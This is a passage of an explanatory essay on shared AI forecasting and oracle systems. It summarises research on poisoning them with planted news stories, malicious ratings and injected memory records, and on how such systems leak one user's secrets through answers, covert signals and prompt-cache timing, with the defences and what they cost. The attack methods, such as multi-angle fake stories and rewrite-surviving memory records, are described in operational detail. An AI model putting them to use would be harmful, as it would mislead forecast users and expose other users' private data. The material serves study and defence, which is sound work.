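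The profit figures are less certain. Among some 243,000 accounts, 821 gained a total of $8.2 million in the manipulated periods of the first two months and roughly broke even in the others. Dai and colleagues selected these accounts because each had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Traders who were merely lucky in those periods would meet the same criteria, and would also tend to break even in the others. Because one side's gains are the other side's losses, the remaining accounts must have lost money as a group. Polymarket's public trading record also doesn't show who placed the orders on Binance or what those orders cost. The $8.2 million is therefore a rough measure of what the manipulators earned.

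The study's theoretical model supports only part of Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can improve a price. In the model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late order may come from a manipulator with no information, so they offer better terms. This makes trading easier, as Hanson and Oprea would expect, but the closing price contains less information, partly because the manipulator replaces a trader who might have had some. Five minutes may also be too short for traders to do new research in response to higher profits.

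False settlements can also damage an AI forecaster that is not involved in the bet. If its developers train or score it on these contracts, a sound forecast of 90% looks wrong whenever someone buys a false settlement for the opposite outcome.

### AI systems that decide who won

Many questions can't be settled by a price feed, so someone has to judge whether a politician resigned or a company met a deadline. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can put down a deposit and propose an answer. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set time, between two hours and two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of UMA's digital tokens settle these disputes by vote, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit part of their holdings. A token holder who has also bet on the question has a financial interest in one of the answers. As a safeguard, a controlling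 share of the tokens should cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the result. That becomes harder to guarantee as bets on single questions grow.

An AI system could do this work more cheaply, and UMA already has one that costs about half a cent per question. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on 1,189 settled questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. For each question, the models read the same set of up to ten web sources and answered yes or no. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what AI can now do, but the overlap in their errors is still instructive.

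The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, although three models that made independent errors would have reached about 91% by simple majority. Meta's model was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek's was wrong. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show's new season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". A bettor who knows that a system treats missing evidence as a "no" could exploit this without planting any evidence, by betting on "no" whenever confirmation is likely to be hard to find.

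In another version, the models read each other's reasoning before answering again, and accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confident models that led others to abandon correct answers, but the discussion changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That is far too few to explain a shortfall of about 80 questions. Most of the difference must predate the discussion, so the test is weak evidence against letting models discuss their answers.

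Kota proposes that the AI settle a question only if all three models agree with high confidence, and that people judge the rest. The models met this standard on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 58% of the time.

Nobody tried to mislead the models in this test. Kota leaves planted sources to later work, but notes that a false page would reach all three models because they share one search. If only two models accepted the page's claim, the system would send the question to a person, but if all three did, it would settle the question automatically. The 97.9% figure comes from questions on which no bettor is known to have tampered with the evidence. A bettor who did tamper would aim for confident agreement among all three models, because that avoids human review.

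## Attack experiments: planting false information in a shared AI system

Kota left the study of planted evidence to later work, but other researchers have planted false evidence in AI systems and measured how often it changes the answers. One user's false report can affect another user's answer in three ways. The system may retrieve a document that the attacker published, its developer may train it on the attacker's ratings, or it may store the attacker's conversations in memory that it also uses to answer other users.

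| Route | What the attacker needs | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | A page that the search will find | Anyone who asks a related question, on any system that finds the page | Until the page disappears or other pages outrank it |
| Ratings used in training | An ordinary account, and a developer who trains on ratings | Every user of the retrained model | Until later training removes it |
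| Shared memory | An account on a system that pools its users' memories | People who share the memory and ask related questions | Until someone deletes the record or honest records crowd it out |

### One invented news story

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies an attacker who knows only the question an AI forecaster will answer, and never sees the model, its searches or its forecasts. The attacker publishes one invented news story that favours a chosen answer. The stories read like ordinary wire reports and contained no instructions to the AI. After one story reported that a US regulator had fined Disney $2.5 billion, a system's five-day forecast for Disney's shares changed from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall.

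The tests used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic data, the latter taken from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. For each period, Zhang and Stadie collected two weeks of real news from 2026 in a fixed archive. They first put the invented story into the model's context, ahead of four genuine passages, to test its effect once a system has read it. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, the story reversed 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the others. When they ran the stock questions twice with no story, 17% of forecasts reversed by chance.

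When a genuine article that the system had not retrieved was put in the same position, it changed 22% of decisions on stock questions and 17% on the others, compared with 64% and 52% for the invented stories. An extra document alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. But the attacker's stories were written to bear on the question and the genuine articles were not, so the comparison doesn't show that false information influences models more than true information does. If Disney had received a $2.5 billion fine, a good forecaster would have lowered its forecast too.

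Models can't tell whether recent news is true. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented stories, but also 46% of the genuine passages. At these rates, if one passage in a hundred were fake, only about 2% of the flagged passages would be fake. The models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was fake, identifying it 94% of the time, but a forecaster in real use doesn't get that hint. Of the written explanations for single-search forecasts, 95% relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned it.

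### Wider searches find more false stories

A planted story has no effect unless the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie added the stories to the archive and let five simple systems, each working from a handful of passages, search it themselves. Four found the story in 2% to 4% of runs on stock questions, and the fifth found it in 15%. Publishing eight near-identical copies instead of one raised the rate only from 21% to 28% on a subset of questions, because the copies competed with each other. Publishing four versions of the story that presented the event from different angles, such as company earnings or the wider economy, raised it from 25% to 59%.

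The best AI forecasters also approach a question from many angles, which exposes them to such stories. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two systems in commercial use from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents that search separately and a supervisor that reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent runs. On stock questions, at least one agent or run found the story 88% of the time in the AIA system and 90% in the Grok system, compared with 17% for the best simple system on the same questions.

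The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that the story reversed. In the last three columns, the systems did their own searching.

| Questions | Single search, story placed in context | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 51% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 88% | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic data | 83% | 30% | 46% | 57% |

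The two 33% figures for stocks have different causes. The single-search system rarely found the story, so most of its reversals happened by chance. The AIA Forecaster usually found it, but each agent read it among about 22 passages instead of five, which diluted its influence. The amount of dilution depended on the model. When Zhang and Stadie made sure every agent saw the story, the AIA design reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts with three other companies' models and 96% with Grok 4.20.

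In 29% of the runs in which every agent saw the story, the AIA supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs.

These experiments tested rebuilt systems with the architecture of working forecasters, not the live products. The rebuilt systems searched archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, where a planted story has far less competition than on the open web. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used a much larger collection of 17.4 million news articles and searched those from the 60 days before each forecast. Its systems still retrieved the planted articles for 84% of question–article pairs. They ran several searches per question and kept more results than Zhang and Stadie's simple systems, so both studies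 indicate that a wide search tends to find a story written for the question.

Lu and Zhang's forecasters were built on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and answered 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. In one forecaster, adding a single article slanted towards "yes" moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five such articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30%, so about 44 percentage points of the five-article effect came from the slant. A forecaster's estimate of the probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95% after it read five invented reports of missing reserves.

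These were weak forecasters even before the attack. The best had a Brier score of 0.184 (lower is better), while answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127 and market prices scored 0.074. The results alone would therefore be weak evidence about good forecasters. But Zhang and Stadie's models were much more capable and also followed the planted stories, which suggests that using a stronger model does not solve the problem.

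Better filtering for relevance didn't help either. Lu and Zhang's forecasters rated each document's relevance from 1 to 6. Planted articles averaged 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, because the attacker had written directly about the subject. A stricter version of one forecaster kept at most five documents, and on average 3.7 of them were the attacker's. This version made better forecasts when nobody attacked it, but planted articles shifted its forecasts more.

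### Why the accuracy record may look normal

A company that relies on a manipulated forecaster may see no decline in the forecaster's track record. Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with later prices.

| Stock questions | Right direction without the story | Right direction with the story |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 52% |
| Attacker's direction turned out right | 46% | 86% |
| Attacker's direction turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |

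The attacker's guesses were right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. A user who trades on these forecasts is in effect betting on the attacker's guesses.

Lu and Zhang's results seem to contradict this. When the attacker always argued against their main forecaster's original forecast, five articles worsened its Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. The difference lies mainly in the questions. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that the share-price forecaster did no better than a coin toss even without an attack, so it had no accuracy to lose. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved "yes", so pushing every forecast towards "yes" worsened their main forecaster's score to 0.43, while pushing every forecast towards "no" slightly improved it, to 0.177.

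Average accuracy therefore does not reveal the attack when the attacker is right about as often as the forecaster. If Zhang and Stadie's rates held for an attacker who was right only 20% of the time, the forecaster would be right in about 29% of cases (0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 15%), and an operator would soon notice. But a single bad forecast, which may be all a rival needs, barely changes an average. The attack also works better on questions that resolve soon. On a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, one story reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day forecasts.

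In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, opposite stories planted about the same question didn't cancel each other out, and neither side controlled the result. With one story for each side in the context, the AI systems made bolder forecasts, whereas a cautious forecaster would have become less sure. The share of forecasts predicting a move too small to act on fell from 68% without any story to 31% with both, and the typical predicted move nearly doubled. One system, given a story about a large contract for Texas Instruments and another about an antitrust suit against the company, predicted a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the suit did. Of the 614 written explanations, 83% mentioned that the stories conflicted, but none hedged about the direction of the move.

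### What it costs to keep false stories out

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. The first is a filter that removes any retrieved passage the model judges to be fabricated. It cut reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the rate that occurs by chance. The second splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median, so one story can affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%.

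Each defence has a weakness that an attacker can easily exploit. The filter removed almost every wholly invented story but only 35% of genuine articles in which the attacker had changed one fact. These altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. Splitting the archive fails when copies land in several parts. Four differently framed stories raised reversals from 15% to 38%. Lu and Zhang found the same weakness in a similar defence. It withstood one article, but five articles moved 52% of forecasts.

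Together, the two defences kept reversals to 11% against four invented stories and 7% against four altered articles, close to the 9% that occurred by chance. With sixteen altered copies, reversals rose to 18%. Zhang and Stadie count the defences as defeated in that case, under a rule they set in advance, but with 42 questions the difference between 18% and 9% could also be due to chance.

Even when nobody attacked, the combined defences changed 29% of the system's decisions, compared with 9% when it was simply rerun. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news, raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%, and required 48 model calls per forecast. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy, but accuracy was already near 50%, so the test could easily have missed one. An operator who searches the open web can't split it into parts and so can use only the filter.

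Restricting the search to known publishers helps only if the operator can verify where an article came from. In Lu and Zhang's tests, a list of 2,000 approved publishers completely blocked articles from obscure sites, but relabelling the same articles with approved names restored their full effect. The forecasts moved by about 21 percentage points whether the label named a major news agency or an unknown site.

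Verification doesn't help when outsiders can write on an approved site. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that search the web and write reports on subjects such as investments and restaurants. The agents kept returning to the same pages on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could make agents retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. Excluding user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

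### Ratings that retrain the model

A planted page influences an answer only while the system can find it. Ratings can have a more lasting effect, because some developers use them to train later versions of a model. A user can choose the question and how to rate the answer, but not the model's wording. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) overcame this limit by asking questions that sometimes led the model to give a false answer, and approving that answer whenever it appeared.

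Hillel and colleagues first tested the upper limit of what such training could do by writing false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Ordinary users can't edit the training data, so the researchers next allowed the attacker only to ask questions and rate answers. The rate at which a model accepted an imaginary animal as real in multiple-choice tests rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the method. Each training set contained 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious.

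Ratings rarely made the model state a false fact unprompted. In open-ended questions about the imaginary animal or fake financial news, it went back to its original answers even after up to 2,000 malicious ratings. In a larger trial with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Ratings encouraged insecure code more easily, and it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, a rival would find it easier to make a shared forecaster consistently pessimistic about an industry than to make it falsely report a particular bankruptcy.

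Honest ratings gave less protection than might be expected from their number. In multiple-choice tests about fake financial news, a model trained on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share. But 1% is a large share compared with what a bigger service might see. If a service trained on ten million ratings, the same 100 would make up 0.001%, far below any share they tested.

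Hillel and colleagues trained only models of about 7 billion parameters, using data built to imitate user ratings. They used the much larger GPT-5 only to check whether their questions would make it produce the false answer, which it did 43% of the time. They had no access to the safeguards that commercial developers may apply to ratings. With a second common training method, the models gave the false answer in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. The experiments show that ratings can plant a falsehood in a small model, but not that a user has done this to a commercial one.

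### Memory shared between users

Some AI agents keep records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new requests. If all users share these records, one user's conversation can change how the agent handles another's request. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked three such agents using only ordinary requests. They led each agent to reason as if one item stood for another, for example on the pretext that the original was no longer available. The agent stored this reasoning and later applied it to other people's requests.

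On average, 98.2% of the attempts put a false record into memory, and 76.8% of later requests about the targeted item followed the false reasoning. In a simulated web shop with an agent based on GPT-4o, the figure was 98.9%. A seller could use such an attack to send a competitor's customers to its own product.

However, the agents' memories were nearly empty at the start. Two of the three had no records and the third had four, and the researchers added only 30 to 50 honest requests alongside the attack. When they increased the honest requests from 25 to 100 for an agent that looked up patients' records, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31%. The rate stayed above 80% in the shop and in a test involving medicines, so honest use doesn't always weaken the attack so quickly.

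In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the patient-records agent with GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and about 7% of the time with six honest records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. When the agent retrieved ten records for each request instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%, because the false records were more likely to be among them. They tested only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. *SMSR* (2026) derives a formal guarantee from the same dilution of false records by honest ones.

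Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tried to screen records by using a model to score their trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the screen rejected every record, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect trust score, 54 of which were malicious.

Commercial memory software usually extracts a few facts from a conversation and rewrites them instead of storing the whole exchange. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this step defeats most earlier attacks. In two such programs, LangMem and Mem0, the attack by Dong and colleagues worked only 1% to 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues then designed a false record that survives rewriting because part of it looks like a name. One such record among 2,000 honest ones succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across three memory programs. Changing the model made little difference.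 In one of these programs, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The newer attack works only if the victim's request contains a particular phrase. The attacker can hide the phrase in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, but can't use the false record to influence everyone who asks about a subject. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this broader influence with a single conversation. Their false record steered 35.6% of later requests on a topic in one memory system and 18.1% in another. They tuned the record using the internal workings of small open models, but an attacker can't see the internal workings of a closed commercial model. The record also lost influence as conversations accumulated. The system retrieved it for 61% of first requests on the topic, but for 35% on average over the first fifty.

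These studies used real memory programs or published agent designs, but the researchers filled the memories and chose the victims' requests themselves. How many people are exposed depends on how many systems pool users' memories. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacks like Dong and colleagues' impractical, because an attacker would need the victim's login to reach the victim's agent. That objection is fair for a personal assistant, but not for one that a whole team shares. Wang and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for the workplace chat service Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up a common context. The users are usually colleagues, but a channel may also include suppliers or clients with their own interests.

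Pooled memory can mislead people even without an attacker. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents had access to other users' preferences, each labelled with its owner, and were instructed to treat them only as weak hints. Some still applied one person's preferences, such as a liking for business-class flights, to another. Labels like these would help an agent discount a rival's claims only if it took them into account.

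Keeping each user's memory separate prevents one user's conversations from reaching another user directly, but a rival can still plant a false memory through a web page or document. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false information about the user and act on it in later conversations. Deleting the page or document afterwards would not remove the memory.

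## Leakage experiments: what one user can learn about another

A rival who plants nothing in a shared AI system may still learn about its other users. Some information leaks through the content of answers, as when A works out B's report in the two-firm example. If a chatbot has one client's plans in its context, those plans may also change how it words its replies to another client. Other information leaks through how the system runs, such as how quickly it responds or which websites it visits. A filter that checks answers for secrets can't stop this second kind of leakage, because the answers may contain none.

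### How weak clues add up

An answer that reveals almost nothing by itself can still help a rival who can ask again. Suppose firm B has told a shared assistant whether it will cut its prices, and its rival, firm A, puts the chance of a cut at 50%. When A asks about the market, the reply contains a cautious remark 55% of the time if B plans a cut and 45% of the time if it doesn't. A reply with the remark multiplies A's odds of a cut by 11/9, which raises its estimate from 50% to 55%, and a reply without it multiplies the odds by 9/11. If A asks 100 times and 55 replies contain the remark, the odds rise to (11/9)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and A's estimate rises to 88%.

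A could also just guess that B will cut its prices if more than half the replies contain the remark.

| Number of replies | Chance that A guesses right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 401 | 98% |

These figures assume that the replies are independent once B's plan is fixed, but replies from a single model may not be. If the model gives the same reply every time, 401 replies give A no more information than one. If any two replies have a correlation of 0.05 for reasons other than B's plan, 401 replies give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 20. A may be able to reduce the correlation by varying the questions.

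### Secrets that a model refuses to state

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless answers give away a secret. The researchers put a secret number, one to eight digits long, in the context of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as a list of random numbers, and trained small models to guess the secret from the answers.

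The attacks recovered every two-digit secret tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 times. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable when secrets had four or more digits. These are the best results across many kinds of request and several guessing methods, so an attacker who had to choose a request and a method in advance might do worse.

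The models seem to reveal the number by avoiding it. If a model protecting the number 42 picks at random from the other 99 numbers between 00 and 99, it takes about 510 picks on average, or 26 lists of 20, for every number except 42 to appear. When Fairoze and colleagues added other numbers to the context without telling the model to protect them, guesses about those numbers were no better than chance.

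Stricter confidentiality instructions can increase leakage. When Opus was given a long, formal confidentiality policy, the researchers guessed 64% of the digits of its two-digit secrets, compared with 5% when it was given a one-line request to keep the number private (chance is 10%). GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini leaked about equally under every wording. The researchers guessed the digits using models trained on answers given under a different instruction, so some of the difference may reflect how well those models worked with the new wording.

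A rival may only want to know whether a particular fact is in the context. In a test with one user's stored memories, a trained model detected 64% of the memories in Opus's context and wrongly reported 32% of the memories that weren't there. A positive result therefore doubles the odds that a memory was present. An AI judge that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8% of the memories in the context.

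An attacker who can give the model instructions can also make it leak information through a hidden signal. Fairoze and colleagues got personal assistants to reveal a nine-digit Social Security number through the number of exclamation marks in their replies. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 trials, which a simple filter would catch, but Gemini never wrote it openly.

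In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested secret words instead of numbers. They gave each model a word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. An AI guesser then saw two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Model | Right guesses, model told not to reveal the word | Right guesses, model told to avoid anything associated with it |
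|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained the secret word. A score far below 50% also helps a rival, who can reverse the guesses and turn 9% into 91%. When told to avoid everything associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and furniture. Under the same instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse", so someone who read several of the stories could have found that secret by elimination. Larger models don't solve the problem. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, but one with 70 billion scored 84%.

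A plain request for secrecy reduced leakage in most of these models, unlike the confidentiality policies for numbers. Without that request, the guesser was right at least 97% of the time for four of the five models tested. The difference probably arises because a word in the prompt gives the model something to write about, so asking for secrecy removes part of an existing signal, whereas a secret number doesn't affect a list of random numbers until an instruction gives the model a reason to avoid it.

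A rival benefits most from this leakage if it already has a short list of possibilities. When the guesser had to name the word without options, it succeeded for 45 of 210 stories under the plain instruction and only 2 of 210 under the stricter one. But rivals often have such a list, such as a competitor entering a market or staying out.

In both studies, the researchers put the secret in the same context as the request, and no other user was involved. The results show what can leak if an operator lets one user's data into the context a model uses to answer another user, for example through pooled memory. They are not evidence of leakage between separate conversations.

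### Reused computation

One user's information can affect another user's answer even when the text containing it is not in the model's context for that answer. A language model turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, called encodings, which also reflect the text that came before. In *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, Bai and Eisner (2025) saved time by letting one AI agent reuse the encodings of another agent's messages. These encodings can carry traces of private text that the sending agent had read.

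In the test, two agents, Alice and Bob, played a Prisoner's Dilemma, both using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent received private instructions and made a private plan. They then talked and chose whether to cooperate. The table shows how often Bob cooperated.

| Alice's private instruction | Encodings computed afresh | Encodings reused | Reused, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
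| No set strategy | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

Reuse made Bob less cooperative even when Alice was told to cooperate. It also made the model worse at maths problems, so general disruption may explain some of the drop. Still, Bob's cooperation fell by 26 points when Alice was told to defect and by less than 10 when she was told to cooperate, which is good evidence that private information reached Bob. But when asked to predict Alice's choice, Bob showed no sign of having worked out her strategy.

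The experimenters wrote the private instructions, but Alice's never appeared in Bob's context. Extra training brought Bob's behaviour close to normal, though Bai and Eisner warn that it gives no strict guarantee. Computing the encodings afresh for each agent removes this leak. Reusing them lets a response start two to six times sooner, but it saved only about 3% of the total running time in Bai and Eisner's three main tests. In some other set-ups, reuse made the whole task more than twice as fast.

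### Response times and shared caches

Commercial services commonly reuse encodings only when two requests begin with exactly the same text. Reuse makes the response start sooner and barely affects the answer. If customers share the store of encodings, called a cache, a rival can send a text and judge from the delay whether someone else sent it recently. A firm with a leaked copy of a competitor's planning document could check whether anyone had recently sent it to the service.

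Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found that seven of them, including OpenAI, shared caches among all customers. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. By November 2026, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, described separating caches by account as the providers' usual practice.

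Some intermediaries undo that separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept each account's cache separate when customers connected directly. But many customers reach these providers through OpenRouter, which forwards requests under its own accounts, so the providers treated its customers as a single customer. Two different OpenRouter customers shared Groq's cache in every test and OpenAI's in about 5% of tests. Customers who supplied their own provider accounts got separate caches.

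In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 28 widely used closed models on OpenRouter and found that customers could still detect each other's cached text for 12 of them. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results.

Reading an unknown text is much harder than checking for a known one. Gu and colleagues could not do it, partly because each guess goes into the cache and then looks like someone else's text. Sun and colleagues succeeded on a route that reported how many tokens (words or pieces of words) came from the cache. A correct guess at the next word raised that count by one. They corrected for their own cached guesses and recovered eight words in a row, each from four known options. Guessing one word at a time took 32 guesses instead of up to 65,536, though the checks raised the total to 258 requests. With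 2,048 options for each word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests.

In these cache studies the researchers played both customers, but they used separate accounts on live commercial services, so the studies are closer to the situation of real rivals than the tests with planted secrets. An attacker learns less from the cache, however, because a match shows only that some customer sharing it sent the text, not which one.

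An AI agent that searches the web can also reveal a user's question to anyone who can see the user's network traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70 to 140 sites per question, and that an observer could reconstruct much of what the user had asked from the sites and the timing of the visits. An internet provider can see this traffic, but an ordinary rival can't. Disguising or restricting the visits made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

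### What the protections cost

Keeping each user's data in a separate context prevents it from shaping the wording of another user's answers. But the oracle then can't use what one user knows to improve another's forecast. If the oracle does combine their reports, as in the two-firm example, A can still subtract its own report from the combined result to learn about B's, even with separate contexts.

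Separate caches remove the timing clue, and Gu and colleagues expected them to lose little of caching's benefit, because different users would rarely send long texts with the same opening. But many AI agents now begin every request with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests with such openings to estimate the added expense. Complete separation made the requests 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive as full sharing. Sharing only the public instructions made them 1.7% to 2.5% more expensive than full sharing and exposed no private text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, simulated a similar split and estimated that it keeps 93% of the benefit of caching. Such a split requires the operator to identify correctly which text is public.

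Another option is to share the cache but hide its effect on timing. *Mirage* (2026) points out that random delays would have to be so long that they cancel the gain in speed. Sun and Xiao instead delay only the responses that were sped up by another user's text, releasing them when they would have been ready without it. Users lose the speedup on those responses, but the operator still saves the computation. Their system handled 98% as many requests as with unrestricted sharing, compared with 95% when each account had its own cache.

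With this protection, a rival who tests whether a text is in the cache is right at most about 53.5% of the time, compared with up to 99% without it. But if a competitor used the same text every day, a rival could take the majority result of 401 independent tests and be right about 92% of the time. This would be slow, because the rival would have to wait between tests for its own copy to leave the cache. The protection assumes that a rival can't detect a cache match from delays to unrelated requests. Sun and Xiao found no sign of such delays on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

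Limits on repeated questions work well against guessing a cached text word by word, which takes thousands of requests for any realistic secret. They do less to stop leakage through answers. The attack on four-digit numbers needed only four questions to the system holding the secret, because each answer contained about 100 numbers. The attacker had already sent the other 200,000 questions to the public version of the model, where the targeted system's operator would not see them. Those questions cost about $5,000 for Opus. Limits also inconvenience honest users with many questions, and a firm with ten accounts can ask ten times as many questions as a firm with one.

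The fewer possible answers a question has, the less each answer can reveal. A rival would need at least 14 yes-or-no answers to identify a four-digit number, but could in principle do it with two forecasts in whole percentages. In Holtzman and West's experiment, short jokes leaked nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words.

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how much less useful hints become when they are vague. It used a game in which a player gives a hint that a partner who knows the secret word should recognise but an outsider should not. On scales where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, hints that only restated the category scored 8 for leakage and 31 for usefulness. GPT-5.4's hints scored 50 for leakage and 63 for usefulness. People's hints leaked less than GPT-5.4's, at 34, and were more useful, at 91.

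Rounding the token counts that a service reports also helps partly. When Sun and colleagues rounded the counts down to multiples of eight, a correct guess was detectable at 16 or 17 of 192 positions instead of all 192. But an attacker may be able to add known text so that the next correct guess crosses a rounding boundary.

Adding noise to answers is a poor defence if rivals can keep asking. If the oracle adds a new random error of about 10 percentage points to each forecast, the average of 100 answers is typically off by only 1 point, while an honest user who asks once gets the full error. The oracle could repeat the same error whenever it gets the same question, but a rival could rephrase it.

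Differential privacy lets an operator measure this weakness, because the privacy parameters of successive answers add up. At ε = 0.1 per answer, changing one user's report can make a given series of 100 answers up to about 22,000 times as likely. The operator therefore has to cap the total across all the accounts a rival controls. Even with a cap, noise in the answers does not hide response times.

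## Shared pricing, bidding and navigation systems in use

Landlords who used RealPage's rent-setting software were real competitors, and they gave it their private data in exchange for rent recommendations. In most of the leakage experiments, by contrast, the researchers invented both the secret and the rival.

### What RealPage collected and what it sent back

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, drew rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections from the programs landlords used to run their buildings. For AI Revenue Management, RealPage trained one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a unit and two more to predict whether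 a current tenant would renew. The software used these forecasts, along with data on competing buildings, to recommend a rent. In a third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), landlords typed in the data themselves, and some of it was also private.

This made RealPage a shared oracle with private answers. Each landlord saw recommendations only for its own units, but its rivals' reports helped shape them. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that the three products covered 4.2 million homes, including more than 30% of homes in buildings with at least 20 units. Landlords could reject recommendations, but managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of them.

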